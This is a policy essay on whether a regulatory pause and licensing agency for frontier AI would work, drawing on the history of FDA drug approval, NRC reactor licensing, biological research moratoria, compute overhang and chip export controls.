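Tests provide much better grounds for refusing a model than for approving one, because a few confirmed successes can prove that the model has a dangerous ability, but no practical number of failed attempts can prove that it doesn't. A refusal can still be mistaken, since a high score may come from memorised answers, cheating or an undefended target. Examiners should therefore repeat an important result with new tasks and realistic defences before they reject a model. They should also check whether weaker models already on sale can do the same thing,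 as Anthropic did when the government suspended Fable 5.

Tests can support approving a model whose abilities are far below a dangerous level. If the model fails the easy parts of an attack even when skilled testers give it plenty of computing power and extra training for the task, better prompting is unlikely to make it a serious threat. Most models other than the largest would probably fail in this way, so an approval agency could be useful even if it couldn't judge every frontier model.

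For a model near or above the threshold, a passed test justifies at most a narrower approval. The agency could approve one version for vetted customers, with specified tools and safeguards, and widen access as evidence accumulated. If 30,000 monitored uses produced no serious incident, the plausible upper bound on the rate of such incidents would fall to about one in 10,000 uses. This approach suits harms that monitors can detect and people can repair, such as small data leaks, but not a harm like an engineered pandemic, because the first incident could be the catastrophe the agency was supposed to prevent.

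Many test results will remain inconclusive. The outcome in those cases depends on whether the law puts the burden of proof on the developer, as drug law does, or on the government, as the FRONTIER Act would.

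## What drug and nuclear regulation show about slowing an industry

When test results are inconclusive, an agency may approve a dangerous model or refuse a safe one. Some supporters of a regulatory pause expect officials to make the second mistake more often. *Pause For Thought* sets out their argument that regulation "fails in a predictable direction": it generally stops bad things, but it stops good things too. Alexander writes that the United States has had no major nuclear accident since the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began work in 1975, because the commission let nobody build a reactor until 2023. He says the FDA makes sure that medicines are safe and fairly effective, but it approves very few, and hundreds of thousands of people die because of the delays. His third example is San Francisco, where officials prevent bad housing by approving almost no new housing.

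If an AI regulator behaved the same way, progress would slow by orders of magnitude or stop, but the AI that people used would be safe. Alexander calls this depressing for anyone who expects AI to cause little worse than spam, but suggests that someone who fears AI will destroy the world should perhaps accept it.

The housing example shows only that officials can slow an industry, since the houses they blocked probably wouldn't have endangered anyone. Drugs and reactors are better tests because both can kill people and have long regulatory records.

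### The 1962 drug law

Before 1962, a company could sell a new drug unless the FDA objected on safety grounds, normally within 60 days. Even under this weak law, an FDA medical officer, Frances Kelsey, kept the sedative thalidomide off the American market while it was causing severe birth defects in Europe. The FDA's refusal prevented a much larger disaster, but because the law hardly regulated experiments, it couldn't prevent the harm that doctors did before approval. Seidman reports in *The Politics of Policy Analysis* (1977) that 1,200 American doctors received more than 2.5 million "experimental" tablets and gave them to about 20,000 patients. Ten deformed babies were born to women who took these tablets early in pregnancy.

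Congress responded by requiring companies to prove that new drugs worked, giving the FDA control over human trials and ending automatic approval. The number of new drugs then fell sharply. Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, found that companies introduced an average of 41.5 drugs containing a new chemical each year from 1951 to 1962, but only 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970.

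To estimate what would have happened without the law, Peltzman fitted a model to data from 1948 to 1962. He assumed that companies want to offer more drugs when prescriptions and spending on doctors rise, and he estimated that each year they close about two-thirds of the gap between the number they want and the number that exist. The model predicted about 41 new drugs a year after 1962. The actual number was about 25 a year lower, and Peltzman attributed the whole shortfall to the law.

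Peltzman found almost no benefit to offset this. If companies had been fooling doctors with useless drugs before 1962, sales of new drugs should have dropped as doctors learned the truth, but they hardly changed over four years. He estimated the net loss to consumers at roughly $330 million to $400 million a year, equivalent to a 5–10% tax on prescriptions, but warned that these figures were rough orders of magnitude. He also left the law's effect on drug safety to a longer study, so his article tests only the claim that regulators block good products.

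Peltzman's method has several weaknesses. Drug introductions had already fallen from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the 1962 law passed. His model explains that fall well, but it rests on only 15 yearly observations. Steady sales are also weak evidence that a drug works because, as Seidman points out, doctors can learn little from experience without large controlled experiments. The expert review that followed the law found nearly a third of the older products ineffective, although many of those were combinations and copies that Peltzman's main analysis left out.

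The most serious criticism is that Peltzman blamed the law for everything his model couldn't explain. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (1978), list other possible causes: researchers may have used up the easiest discoveries, thalidomide may have made doctors and companies more cautious, and better science may have led companies to do more safety tests even without the law. To separate the law's effect from these, they compared the United States with the United Kingdom, which had the same science and suffered more from thalidomide but didn't require proof of effectiveness until 1971.

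Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, the number of new drugs discovered per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and threefold in the United Kingdom. If the British decline reflects every cause except the American law, that law roughly doubled the cost of discovering a drug. Using fuller statistical models, Grabowski and colleagues estimated that the law multiplied the cost by 1.8 to 2.3, which accounts for more than a third of the total rise. They chose assumptions that would understate the law's effect. Peltzman was probably right that the law greatly reduced innovation, but wrong that it explained the whole decline.

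### Review time and the cost of trials

The average time the FDA took to approve a new drug rose from seven months in 1962 to 27 months after 1967. The time companies spent on development rose much more, from a couple of years in the early 1960s to most of a decade by 1976, according to the Cato Institute. As an example of the extra work, Seidman reports that the drug company Parke-Davis submitted 430 pages to the FDA for a drug it marketed in 1958 and about 72,000 pages for an anaesthetic ten years later.

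This supports Carpenter and Ezell's view that most of the burden of approval comes from the experiments a company has to do beforehand, and much less from the agency's decision. Hiring more reviewers would therefore have recovered only part of the lost time. The quickest approvals of recent years also depended on faster trials. In 2020, companies overlapped the stages of their Covid vaccine trials and built factories before they had results. The FDA then authorised the first vaccine three weeks after the application. *Peltzman Revisited*, a newer analysis of the costs of drug regulation, describes the net benefits of that acceleration as unprecedented.

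The FDA no longer approves only a trickle of new drugs. It approved 50 in 2024, more than the yearly average before 1962, although the two counts use slightly different definitions. Companies now spend far more on research for each drug. Scannell, who studies drug research, finds the same long decline in its productivity on many measures, but warns that averages can mislead because a few drugs account for most of the benefit and revenue.

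### Faster reviews after 1992

In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies for reviewing their applications. The fees paid for hundreds of new reviewers, and in return the agency accepted target dates for its decisions. The average review fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. A VoxEU column on the law reports that approval times had already been falling by about 2% a year. At that rate, 33 months would have become about 27 by 2001. The fees and targets may therefore account for roughly eight of the 14 months saved.

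Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2005), in *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA*, estimated that earlier access to drugs under the new law saved the equivalent of 180,000 to 310,000 years of life. They estimated the harm from drugs that companies submitted under the law and later withdrew for safety reasons at about 56,000 years, which they called an extreme upper bound. If they are right, the FDA had been too slow before 1992, as Alexander's argument predicts.

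The estimate of the harm may be too low. Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx in 2004 because it increased the risk of heart attacks and strokes. David Graham, an FDA safety official, told the Senate that year that the drug had caused 88,000 to 139,000 heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths in the United States, and that 30–40% of the victims had probably died. By his lowest figures, about 26,000 people died. If each of them lost seven years of life, Vioxx alone would have cancelled out the lower estimate of the gains. Merck disputed Graham's figures, and the FDA might have approved the drug even after a slower review.

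The FDA's deadlines may have caused some mistakes. In 2008 Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues reported that drugs the agency approved just before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later. The FDA objected to the data. CTV News reported that the agency's own figures showed somewhat more withdrawals among such drugs, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Carpenter corrected some errors and kept his conclusion. In his revised figures, 88 drugs approved near a deadline between 1993 and 2005 had a 15% chance of a severe safety problem, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli later challenged a follow-up study by Carpenter's team.

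Downing and colleagues found a similar pattern in a separate 2017 study of 222 new drugs that the FDA approved between 2001 and 2010. Companies withdrew only three for safety reasons, but nearly a third of the drugs had a later safety event, usually a new warning. These events were more common among drugs approved close to a deadline. Alexander's claim that approved medicines are safe is therefore reasonable only if officials keep monitoring them after approval.

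The FDA can also be too permissive. In 1995 it approved the opioid painkiller OxyContin with a label stating that the drug's slow absorption was "believed to reduce" its potential for abuse. Users soon learned to crush the tablets and get the whole dose at once. The trials had shown what happened when patients took the drug as directed, but much of the later harm came from people who didn't. An AI examiner who tested only normal use would likewise miss the dangers of misuse.

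### Reactors since 1975

Alexander's account of nuclear power is wrong on both accidents and construction. On 28 March 1979, four years after the NRC opened, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, and about half the core of one reactor melted. The containment building held in most of the radioactive material, and studies haven't found clear health effects among people nearby. It was still a major accident, the worst at an American commercial nuclear plant.

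The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) might have prevented the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. In 1977 the same kind of valve that stuck open there had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where the operators made a similar mistake, but nobody made sure that operators elsewhere learned from it. The presidential commission that investigated Three Mile Island criticised the NRC for concentrating on licensing new plants and neglecting the safety of those already running. An AI agency that put all its examiners on new applications could likewise neglect incident reports about systems already in use.

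The NRC also allowed a great deal of construction. The United States had fewer than 60 working reactors at the end of 1975 and 112 in 1990. Utilities had ordered all the new ones before the commission existed, but the NRC itself issued some of the construction permits. In 1976, for example, it approved construction of the three reactors at Palo Verde in Arizona, which began operating between 1986 and 1988. The last reactor of that generation, Watts Bar 2 in Tennessee, opened in 2016.

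After the Three Mile Island accident, the NRC imposed something close to a regulatory pause. It stopped issuing operating licences while it revised its safety requirements. It allowed low-power tests again from February 1980 and issued the next full-power licence that August. According to the commission's own short history, it licensed more than forty other reactors in the following nine years.

A narrower version of Alexander's claim is correct. Only two of the reactors whose construction the NRC has authorised since 1978 have entered commercial service, as President Trump pointed out in his May 2025 executive order on the commission. These are the third and fourth reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, which opened in 2023 and 2024. But the NRC licensed 14 new reactors between 2012 and 2018, including the two at Vogtle. Companies abandoned two half-built reactors in South Carolina in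 2017, after spending about $9 billion, and never started on the other ten.

### How much of the decline did regulation cause?

American utilities ordered about 40 reactors in 1973 but only four in 1975, when the NRC had barely begun work. Electricity demand had been growing by about 7% a year, but growth slowed sharply after the 1973 oil crisis, so utilities no longer needed many of the plants they had planned. High interest rates then made slow projects very expensive. Hultman and Koomey (2013) found that about 40% of all reactor cancellations came before Three Mile Island.

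Rising construction costs also discouraged utilities, and regulation played a larger part in this. Charles Komanoff (1981) calculated that the inflation-adjusted cost of building a given amount of nuclear capacity more than doubled between 1971 and 1978, and attributed most of the increase to stricter safety standards. Eash-Gates and colleagues (2020) analyzed costs by component and found that more than half of the increase between 1976 and 1987 came from "soft" factors such as supervising workers. They attributed only part of the rising cost of containment buildings to safety rules.

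These findings don't yield a single figure for regulation's share. Regulation caused some of the soft costs, because when a rule changes halfway through construction, engineers have to redraw plans and workers have to redo what they have built. But regulation wasn't the only cause. NuScale, which designs small reactors, spent more than $500 million preparing its application and waited over three years for the NRC to approve the design. Its first customers cancelled their project in 2023 because the expected price of the electricity had risen too far.

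Since 2024, the government has tried to speed up the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The ADVANCE Act of that year required the NRC to revise its mission so that licensing wouldn't unnecessarily limit the benefits of nuclear power, reduced fees for developers of advanced reactors and set deadlines for some applications. Trump's 2025 order called for a decision on any new reactor within 18 months and a complete rewrite of the commission's rules. In December 2025, NRC staff finished their safety review of a reactor planned by TerraPower. The review took about 18 months, instead of the 27 they had expected. A separate order directed the Energy Department to authorise some test reactors itself, so those reactors don't go through NRC licensing.

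The safety record is better evidence for regulation than Alexander suggests. About a hundred American reactors have run for decades with one core meltdown since 1975, though he attributes the lack of accidents to a lack of reactors. The NRC hasn't always been cautious, either. In 2001 its staff wanted to shut Davis-Besse for an inspection by the end of the year, but the commission let the plant run until February 2002. Workers then found that acid had eaten through the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a thin metal lining to hold the pressure. The NRC's inspector general concluded that concern about the owner's costs had strongly influenced the delay.

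A regulator's record also leaves out the harm its decisions cause in other industries. When the Tennessee Valley Authority shut its reactors for safety reasons in 1985, coal plants replaced nearly all the lost electricity. The shutdown made a nuclear accident less likely, but Severnini (2017) found that air pollution rose near those coal plants and that babies born in the worst-affected places may have weighed less.

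### The throttle as a queue

Regulators can slow an industry without rejecting any applications if they review them more slowly than they arrive. Suppose developers submit 12 frontier models a year and the agency can review eight. The backlog grows by four a year and reaches 12 after three years. A new applicant then waits 12/8 years, or 18 months, before its review begins, and each further year adds six months to the wait.

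Extra staff help much more if they arrive early. If the agency raises its capacity to 12 reviews a year after three years, the backlog stops growing but never shrinks, and new applicants still wait a year. If it raises capacity to 16, clearing the backlog takes another three years. New examiners also need training, which takes experienced examiners away from reviews, so the queue may get longer at first.

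An agency needs some spare capacity even without a backlog, because applications arrive unevenly and some reviews take longer than expected. For an agency that handles one application at a time, a standard formula gives the average wait as

*a* / (*c*(*c* − *a*)) years,

where *a* is the number of applications a year and *c* is the number of reviews the agency can complete. With 12 applications and a capacity of 13, the average wait is about 11 months. With a capacity of 16, it is just over two months. A legislature that funds exactly the number of reviews it expects will therefore get long delays.

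Legislators can also change what happens when time runs out:

| Rule | Position after three years | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| 8 reviews a year, no deadline | 12 models waiting, 18-month wait | Safe models arrive late |
| 16 reviews a year from the start | Short queue, wait of about two months | A larger budget and more scarce experts |
| Firm deadline without more staff | No backlog | Each model gets two-thirds of the usual attention |
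| Default approval | No backlog | 12 models released without a finished review |
| Default refusal | No backlog on paper | 12 models refused without a finished review |

Default approval is the most dangerous choice. If one in ten submitted models is dangerous and officials choose at random which ones to review, there is a 72% chance that at least one of the 12 unreviewed models is dangerous. Officials would reduce that risk by letting through the applications that look safest, but they would be judging them without a full examination. Default refusal protects the public better, but most refused companies would probably apply again, and the backlog would return.

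The FDA uses none of these rules in a pure form. Its targets aren't legally binding, and a drug isn't automatically approved when the agency misses one. Carpenter and his colleagues wanted the agency to rely "more on staffing and less on deadlines", as Psychiatric Times quotes them. The 1992 law added staff and deadlines together, so its results don't show how well either would have worked alone. For AI, adding staff is better than setting deadlines, because deadlines put the most pressure on examiners in difficult cases.

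### How frontier AI differs

An 18-month wait is tolerable for a reactor that may run for 60 years, but it could outlast the commercial life of an AI model. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every four months, the best new model at the end of the wait could handle tasks about 23 times as long as those the model in the queue can handle. Developers would withdraw old applications or not apply at all, so the backlog might never reach 12. The official waiting time would then understate the delay, because it would leave out the models that developers had given up on.

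A shortage of reviews could also make each model a bigger advance on the last, and so more likely to surprise examiners. Suppose six developers each want to release a new model every six months, or 12 applications a year in total. If the agency can review only eight, each developer gets one review every nine months. At the same rate of progress, the length of the tasks models can complete would grow nearly fivefold between one model and the next, instead of nearly threefold.

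An agency reviewing frontier AI models would have few applicants, so it should be able to avoid a long queue. If a review costs $10 million, four more reviews a year would cost $40 million, a small sum compared with the cost of training a frontier model. A long queue would usually mean that Congress had refused to provide enough money or that officials preferred to be slow, although qualified examiners would be harder to find than money. But with so few applicants, the agency would learn slowly, and every refusal would become a political dispute.

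The loss from delay is harder to measure for AI models than for drugs because AI models are general-purpose. Peltzman could count missing drugs and estimate what patients would have paid for them. A delayed AI model might have helped millions of people slightly in thousands of different ways, and nobody could add up the loss.

AI developers can also cause harm before they sell anything, as doctors did with thalidomide. A developer waiting for approval to release a finished model can still use it internally. Nuclear licensing deals with this better than a rule on sales would. A utility needs permission to build a reactor and further permission to load fuel, so a finished reactor without a licence can't melt down. The Shoreham plant on Long Island cost more than $5 billion but never entered commercial service, because state and local officials wouldn't support an evacuation plan.

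### When slowness would help

Someone who thinks the next few generations of AI could cause a catastrophe might welcome an agency that was slow by accident. The delay would give safety researchers more time and let officials learn from models already in use. Workers whose jobs AI threatens might also welcome it. Patients waiting for AI-designed treatments would lose, as would companies that wanted to compete with the models already on sale. The developers of those models might gain, whether or not their models were safe.

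The benefit of delay depends on which step the agency holds up. If developers need approval before training, a queue of applications works much like a pause. Companies can't build the next model until officials reach theirs, although they can still improve their methods and buy more chips. The danger falls if researchers use the time well and nobody trains a similar model elsewhere.

If developers need approval only for release, slow review may do little or nothing to reduce the risk of AI escaping human control, because a company could train several more models during an 18-month wait and use them in-house. The wait would still protect people from misuse by customers.

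The drug and nuclear records support only part of Alexander's argument. Strict approval raised costs and delayed useful products in both industries, though other causes mattered too. Officials usually prevented the dangers they had learned to look for, but they missed some dangers and gave in to pressure over others. AI examiners have much less experience than the FDA or the NRC, so an AI agency could easily be slow and still approve a dangerous model.

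Legislators who want slower progress would do better to write a limit into the law, such as a cap on how much training compute may increase each year, than to rely on delays at an understaffed agency. An understaffed agency delays safe and dangerous models alike, and a new administration could end the delay by hiring more examiners or ordering them to hurry. A statutory limit would apply to training as well as release, and Congress would have to vote to remove it.

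## Whether a pause would hold, and whether it would end

Supporters of a regulatory pause want it to hold until the regulator is ready and then end. It may fail early if developers find ways around it or a rival country ignores it. If only Congress can remove it, it may also stay in force after the regulator is ready.

### Moratoria that ended and moratoria that lasted

Matthew Barnett divides past moratoria on technology into those that soon ended and those that became indefinite bans. Those that ended include the 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA, the 2014 moratorium on gain-of-function research and the FDA's partial halt to consumer genetic tests in 2013. The indefinite bans he lists are the 1958 moratorium on above-ground nuclear tests, which became a treaty in 1963, and many countries' bans on human cloning and heritable gene editing.

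In 2023 Barnett estimated a 10–50% chance that legal restrictions with no fixed end would delay advanced AI by more than ten years. Governments might pass an explicit ban, regulate so strictly that nobody could comply, or keep extending a temporary pause. Germany extended a temporary pause on nuclear power after the Fukushima accident in 2011. It suspended its plans to run nuclear plants for longer and ordered its oldest reactors shut for three months. Those reactors never restarted, and the country closed its last reactors in 2023.

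Barnett expects a temporary AI pause to continue by default, because nobody can prove that a new system is safe. People who want to protect jobs might also defend the pause. In *Pause For Thought*, Alexander quotes Manheim's reply that a policy everyone agreed was irrelevant wouldn't stay in place indefinitely. But Barnett had mostly convinced Manheim that restrictions could delay advanced AI by a decade. Alexander doubts that a pause could last for decades but won't rule it out, since governments often stop things almost by accident, by making them annoying. He thinks a permanent halt would be a disaster. He puts the chance of AI destroying the world at about 20%, but the chance of civilisation collapsing or badly declining within a century without AI at more than 50%.

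Barnett's nuclear example is weaker than it looks. The 1958 moratorium had no inspections and collapsed in September 1961, when the Soviet Union resumed testing. The test ban came in 1963 through a new treaty, which still allowed underground tests.

### Recombinant DNA

The recombinant DNA moratorium is one of the two closest precedents for a regulatory pause. In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different species and grow it in bacteria. Some feared that a common gut bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape and infect people. In July 1974 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment: giving bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, and inserting DNA from animal viruses. They also asked the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest public funder of American medical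 research, to form a committee and write guidelines.

The halt mostly ended seven months later. About 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed that most of the work could resume if the precautions matched the estimated risk. They left the most dangerous experiments on hold.

The NIH guidelines followed in June 1976. They set four levels of physical containment, from ordinary laboratory practice to sealed rooms with airlocks. They also required weakened bacteria for riskier work, so that anything that escaped would die. Researchers had to breed these bacteria first, and the NIH didn't certify the first suitable strain until late 1976, so some experiments had to wait even after the guidelines were issued.

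In July 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, asked Harvard and MIT to stop the riskier recombinant DNA experiments for three months. This very small-scale regulatory pause lasted about seven months, until a panel of residents had studied the question and the council had passed its own safety law.

The NIH relaxed its rules as evidence accumulated. Experts who met in 1977 concluded that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to cause an epidemic. In a test under the strictest containment, researchers exposed mice to bacteria carrying the DNA of a mouse virus and found the bacteria far less infectious than the virus. Starting in 1979, revised guidelines exempted several classes of experiment, and by the early 1980s most of the work was exempt. The FDA approved human insulin from modified bacteria in 1982.

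The NIH guidelines on recombinant DNA worked reasonably well. Researchers in San Francisco broke them in 1977 by using genetic material that the NIH hadn't yet certified, but nobody has traced an outbreak to recombinant DNA work of that period. The hazard also turned out to be much smaller than Berg's group had feared, so the system never had to contain a real disaster, as an AI regulator might.

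### Gain-of-function research

Gain-of-function experiments make a virus more dangerous or more contagious, usually to learn how it might evolve. In 2011 two teams made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets. Flu researchers announced a voluntary 60-day halt in January 2012, and it lasted a year.

The US government stopped funding experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more contagious in mammals in October 2014, after federal laboratories mishandled anthrax and flu samples earlier that year. The halt initially affected 21 projects, but the NIH later let ten of them continue.

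An advisory board then commissioned a long study of the risks and benefits and made recommendations in May 2016. In January 2017 the White House told agencies what kind of review they would need before they could fund such work again. The health department adopted its version on 19 December 2017, requiring a panel of officials to examine risky proposals before the government funded them. The NIH lifted the pause the same day, after 38 months.

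This review system worked less well than the one for recombinant DNA. The panel saw only the proposals that funding staff sent it, and the staff sent very few. In 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the rules didn't specify how likely a dangerous result had to be before a project needed review. The department also kept its early approvals secret until journalists reported them.

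The exceptions also caused problems. In 2016 the NIH let a project on bat coronaviruses in Wuhan continue, on the condition that the researchers stop work and report to the agency if a modified virus grew more than ten times as well as the original. In 2021 the NIH said that the grant holder, EcoHealth Alliance, had not reported such a result promptly. EcoHealth disputed this. A frontier AI developer that had to report its own model's unexpected abilities would face the same temptation to delay reporting.

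A broader policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump ordered a new suspension of federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research until his science office had written a replacement policy. The office missed its 120-day deadline. Federal policy had gone from a pause to a review system and back to a pause in under eight years, so the 2014 moratorium is no longer a clear example of one that ended.

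### What made them end

| Halt | Expected length | Actual length | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear tests, 1958 | One year | 34 months | The Soviet Union resumed testing |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Until scientists understood the hazards better | 7 months for most work, 23 until the NIH guidelines | Graded safety rules |
| Cambridge, 1976 | 3 months | About 7 months | A city safety law |
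| Bird flu research, 2012 | 60 days | About a year | Researchers' agreement, after governments had reviewed the risks |
| Gain-of-function funding, 2014 | Until a new policy | 38 months | A federal review system |
| German reactors, 2011 | 3 months | Permanent | A law that phased out nuclear power |

All four biological halts ended because someone had written rules that officials and researchers could accept, even though no one had proved the research safe. This supports ending an AI pause once a regulator is working, which is a much easier condition to meet than AI being safe. But governments took much longer to write the rules than scientists took to write their own, and every halt either had no deadline or ran past the one it had.

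The biological halts were also narrow, and the affected researchers badly wanted to resume. AI companies would want to resume even more, which makes the endless pause Barnett fears less likely but an early end more likely. Companies might still fail to end a pause, though. Germany closed its reactors even though its power companies wanted to keep them running, after much of the public had opposed nuclear power for decades.

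The NIH could enforce its recombinant DNA guidelines on these biologists by withholding grants, and drug companies followed the guidelines voluntarily. But frontier AI developers pay for their own research, so a government would need a law to stop them.

### The jump when a pause ends

A pause on training doesn't stop companies from buying chips or improving their algorithms. By Larsen's 2023 figures, compute grows about fourfold a year and algorithms improve about 2.5-fold, so effective compute grows about tenfold a year.

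If a government froze frontier training for a year while both trends continued, the first models after the freeze could use up to ten times as much effective compute as the last models before it. After a two-year freeze, they could use a hundred times as much.

The danger of compute overhang is that, after a pause, developers would reach in one step a level they would otherwise have reached gradually. With gradual progress, researchers can find a problem in one model and correct it before the next. Belrose thinks almost all the risk of a catastrophe from misaligned AI comes from sudden jumps, because they leave too little time to notice and fix a fault.

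The size of the jump depends on what the pause leaves alone:

| What continues during the pause | Jump after 1 year | Jump after 2 years |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in compute and better algorithms, at Larsen's rates | 10 times | 100 times |
| Growth in compute, while developers use better algorithms in permitted runs | 4 times | 16 times |
| Better chips and algorithms, but no growth in spending | About 3 times | About 11 times |

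In the middle case, the law caps training compute but allows new models below the cap. Developers use their better algorithms straight away, so capabilities jump less when the pause ends. But the best models keep improving during the pause, by the equivalent of 2.5 times as much compute each year.

The last case uses Belrose's figure that the computing power a dollar buys doubles every two and a half years, or grows about 1.3-fold a year. Most of Larsen's fourfold growth must therefore come from companies spending more, which a pause would probably discourage. Larsen points out that OpenAI found it easier to raise money after GPT-4 had shown what it could do. With no impressive new models, investors might put in less, and progress might never return to its old path.

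tlevin, a commenter on Larsen's essay, thought the size of the jump after a pause depended heavily on how quickly chip supply responds. If manufacturers have committed to their factories years ahead, the chips will arrive regardless. If they cancel a factory or two, the jump will be much smaller. A six-month pause is probably too short to change such plans, but a pause of several years could change them a lot. tlevin added that the jump might still end below the level at which AI becomes dangerous.

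Greg Colbourn's proposal to raise the compute limit in steps, with tests at each, would spread the jump over time, but the steps have to be quick. At Larsen's rates, effective compute doubles about every 3.6 months. If the regulator allowed one doubling every two months after a one-year pause, developers would return to the old trend about 15 months after the pause ended. If the tests for each doubling took four months, developers would keep falling further behind the trend. Cautious testing could therefore cause the long delay that Barnett predicts, even if no official chose to extend the pause.

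### Partial pauses

In *We're Not Ready* (Karnofsky, 2023), Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wrote that he would choose a worldwide pause backed by regulation if the decision were his alone. It would cover general improvements to AI, building more of the chips used for large training runs, and work on the most important algorithms. Developers would resume only as far as they could go with negligible risk of catastrophe, then pause again. He thought this could take decades. He also disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and, through her, had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

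Karnofsky was much less sure about the pauses that governments might actually adopt. Some countries might pause while researchers moved to others. A government might ban large training runs without restricting work on chips, algorithms or improvements to finished models, and progress might be extraordinarily fast once developers found a way around the ban. Loopholes might create an honour system, in which the people most worried about AI stopped working on it while the least worried continued. Officials might also restrict the release of models but not their training.

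For example, he would probably support an American law with broad public support that banned training models with more compute than the best current ones until there was a convincing scientific way to limit the risks. He would support it even if enforcement was weak at first, no other country had joined and chip production continued, because the law would show other countries how serious the threat was. He would oppose a pause by executive order that the next president was likely to cancel, with patchy enforcement and no effect on chips or algorithms. He said he had very little confidence in either judgement.

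Both of Karnofsky's examples would allow a compute overhang. They differ mainly in how long the pause would probably last and how seriously people would take it. By this test, a regulatory pause set by statute is much better than one set by presidential order. A president could quickly revoke the order, perhaps before the regulator had hired anyone, and companies would have good reason to stockpile chips for when the pause ended.

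### Enforcing a pause through chips

Governments can enforce a pause most easily where developers need scarce equipment. A training run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP takes about 12 days on 100,000 chips that each perform 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. With their servers and cooling, those chips might use about 140 megawatts, as much as a small city. An American company couldn't easily hide a site that uses so much power from its own government.

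Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, sort the possible controls into three kinds:

- technical limits built into the chips, such as a cap on operations, or a licence that the owner must renew to keep the chip working
- tracking, through a worldwide register of chips and checks on the customers who buy or rent them
- legal limits on how many chips manufacturers may make and where they may sell them

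They compare enforcement to income tax. An employer withholds tax before the worker is paid, and auditors look for cheating later. A chip that can't join a cluster above a certain size works like withholding, while an inspection of a data centre's records works like an audit. They consider both necessary, but admit that many of the technical limits aren't ready. A government that wanted to pause soon would have to rely mostly on registers, inspections and sales rules.

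The main tool abroad is export control. The companies that design and make the best AI chips, and those that build the chipmaking machines, are mostly in the United States, Taiwan and the Netherlands. Alexander would restrict exports only to countries that neither cooperate with the pausing countries' regulators nor set up their own. He attributes this plan to Manheim, but Manheim's *What's in a Pause?* doesn't mention chip exports. Larsen's position is closer to the plan, since he wanted stronger controls to keep countries with inadequate AI governance from building dangerous systems.

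Alexander's condition is a good one because it gives other countries a reason to join. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons similarly accept inspections and get access to civil nuclear technology. But someone would have to judge whether a foreign regulator was real, since a government could set up an office that approves everything and then ask for chips. The offer also works only if the United States would sell chips to China once China has a regulator, and many American politicians want to keep the best chips from China whatever its rules on AI.

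The US has so far not required China to regulate frontier models as a condition of buying American chips. In December 2025 Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved customers in China in return for a quarter of the revenue.

### Smuggling and relocation

*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) puts the number of AI chips smuggled into China in 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a central estimate of 140,000. On the day of Trump's H200 announcement, American prosecutors said they had broken up a smuggling network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips.

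If each smuggled chip performed 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second, 140,000 of them could complete a run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in about three weeks. Nobody has them all in one building, but a company with a tenth of them could finish in about seven months. Export controls can therefore make a forbidden frontier run slower and more expensive, but they can't reliably prevent one.

Belrose expects a pause to move AI development elsewhere. *Pause For Thought* reprints her list of likely consequences. Illegal laboratories in the pausing countries would rent computing power abroad, and the researchers who care least about safety would take jobs in countries without a pause, sometimes working remotely. Those countries' governments would invest more because they would see a chance to get ahead. Relations between the two sides would become hostile, and some people in the pausing countries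 would want to attack foreign data centres.

A research team can relocate easily, but the chips it needs are much harder to move. Pilz and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, found that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in the large AI clusters they could identify and China about 15%, though their data covered only a minority of the world's clusters. If the pausing countries controlled their own chips and made cloud companies check foreign customers, relocated researchers would have to compete for chips elsewhere. The pausing countries' advantage would shrink as other countries built data centres, so Belrose is probably right that a pause gets harder to enforce with time.

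Barnett compares the problem to tax havens. Most governments would like every country to charge a reasonable minimum tax, but some countries always profit by undercutting the others, and he thinks the profit from advanced AI would be far larger. He concludes that only something like a world government could keep a pause going for decades. Manheim is more hopeful and argues that imperfect agreements usually do some good, citing arms control treaties and the bans on ozone-destroying chemicals and human cloning. Alexander finds the fear of a world dictatorship silly, because treaties usually fail by countries refusing to sign or quietly ignoring them.

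This argument matters less for a regulatory pause than for a total stop. The pause needs to last only as long as it takes to set up an agency, so it doesn't have to hold once people can train a frontier model on a few cheap machines.

### How long one country could pause

Even a two-year pause may be too long for a country acting alone. Epoch AI reported in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps of four to 14 months. In October 2025, it estimated that the best open-weight models from any country were only about three months behind the best models overall. Both averages depend on benchmark scores and cover models released before 2026, so the current gaps may differ.

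If American developers stopped, a rival seven months behind would reach the level of the last American models in about seven months at its old pace. A pause might change that pace:

| Rival's pace during the pause | 4 months behind | 7 months behind | 14 months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| One and a half times as fast | 3 months | 5 months | 9 months |
| Unchanged | 4 months | 7 months | 14 months |
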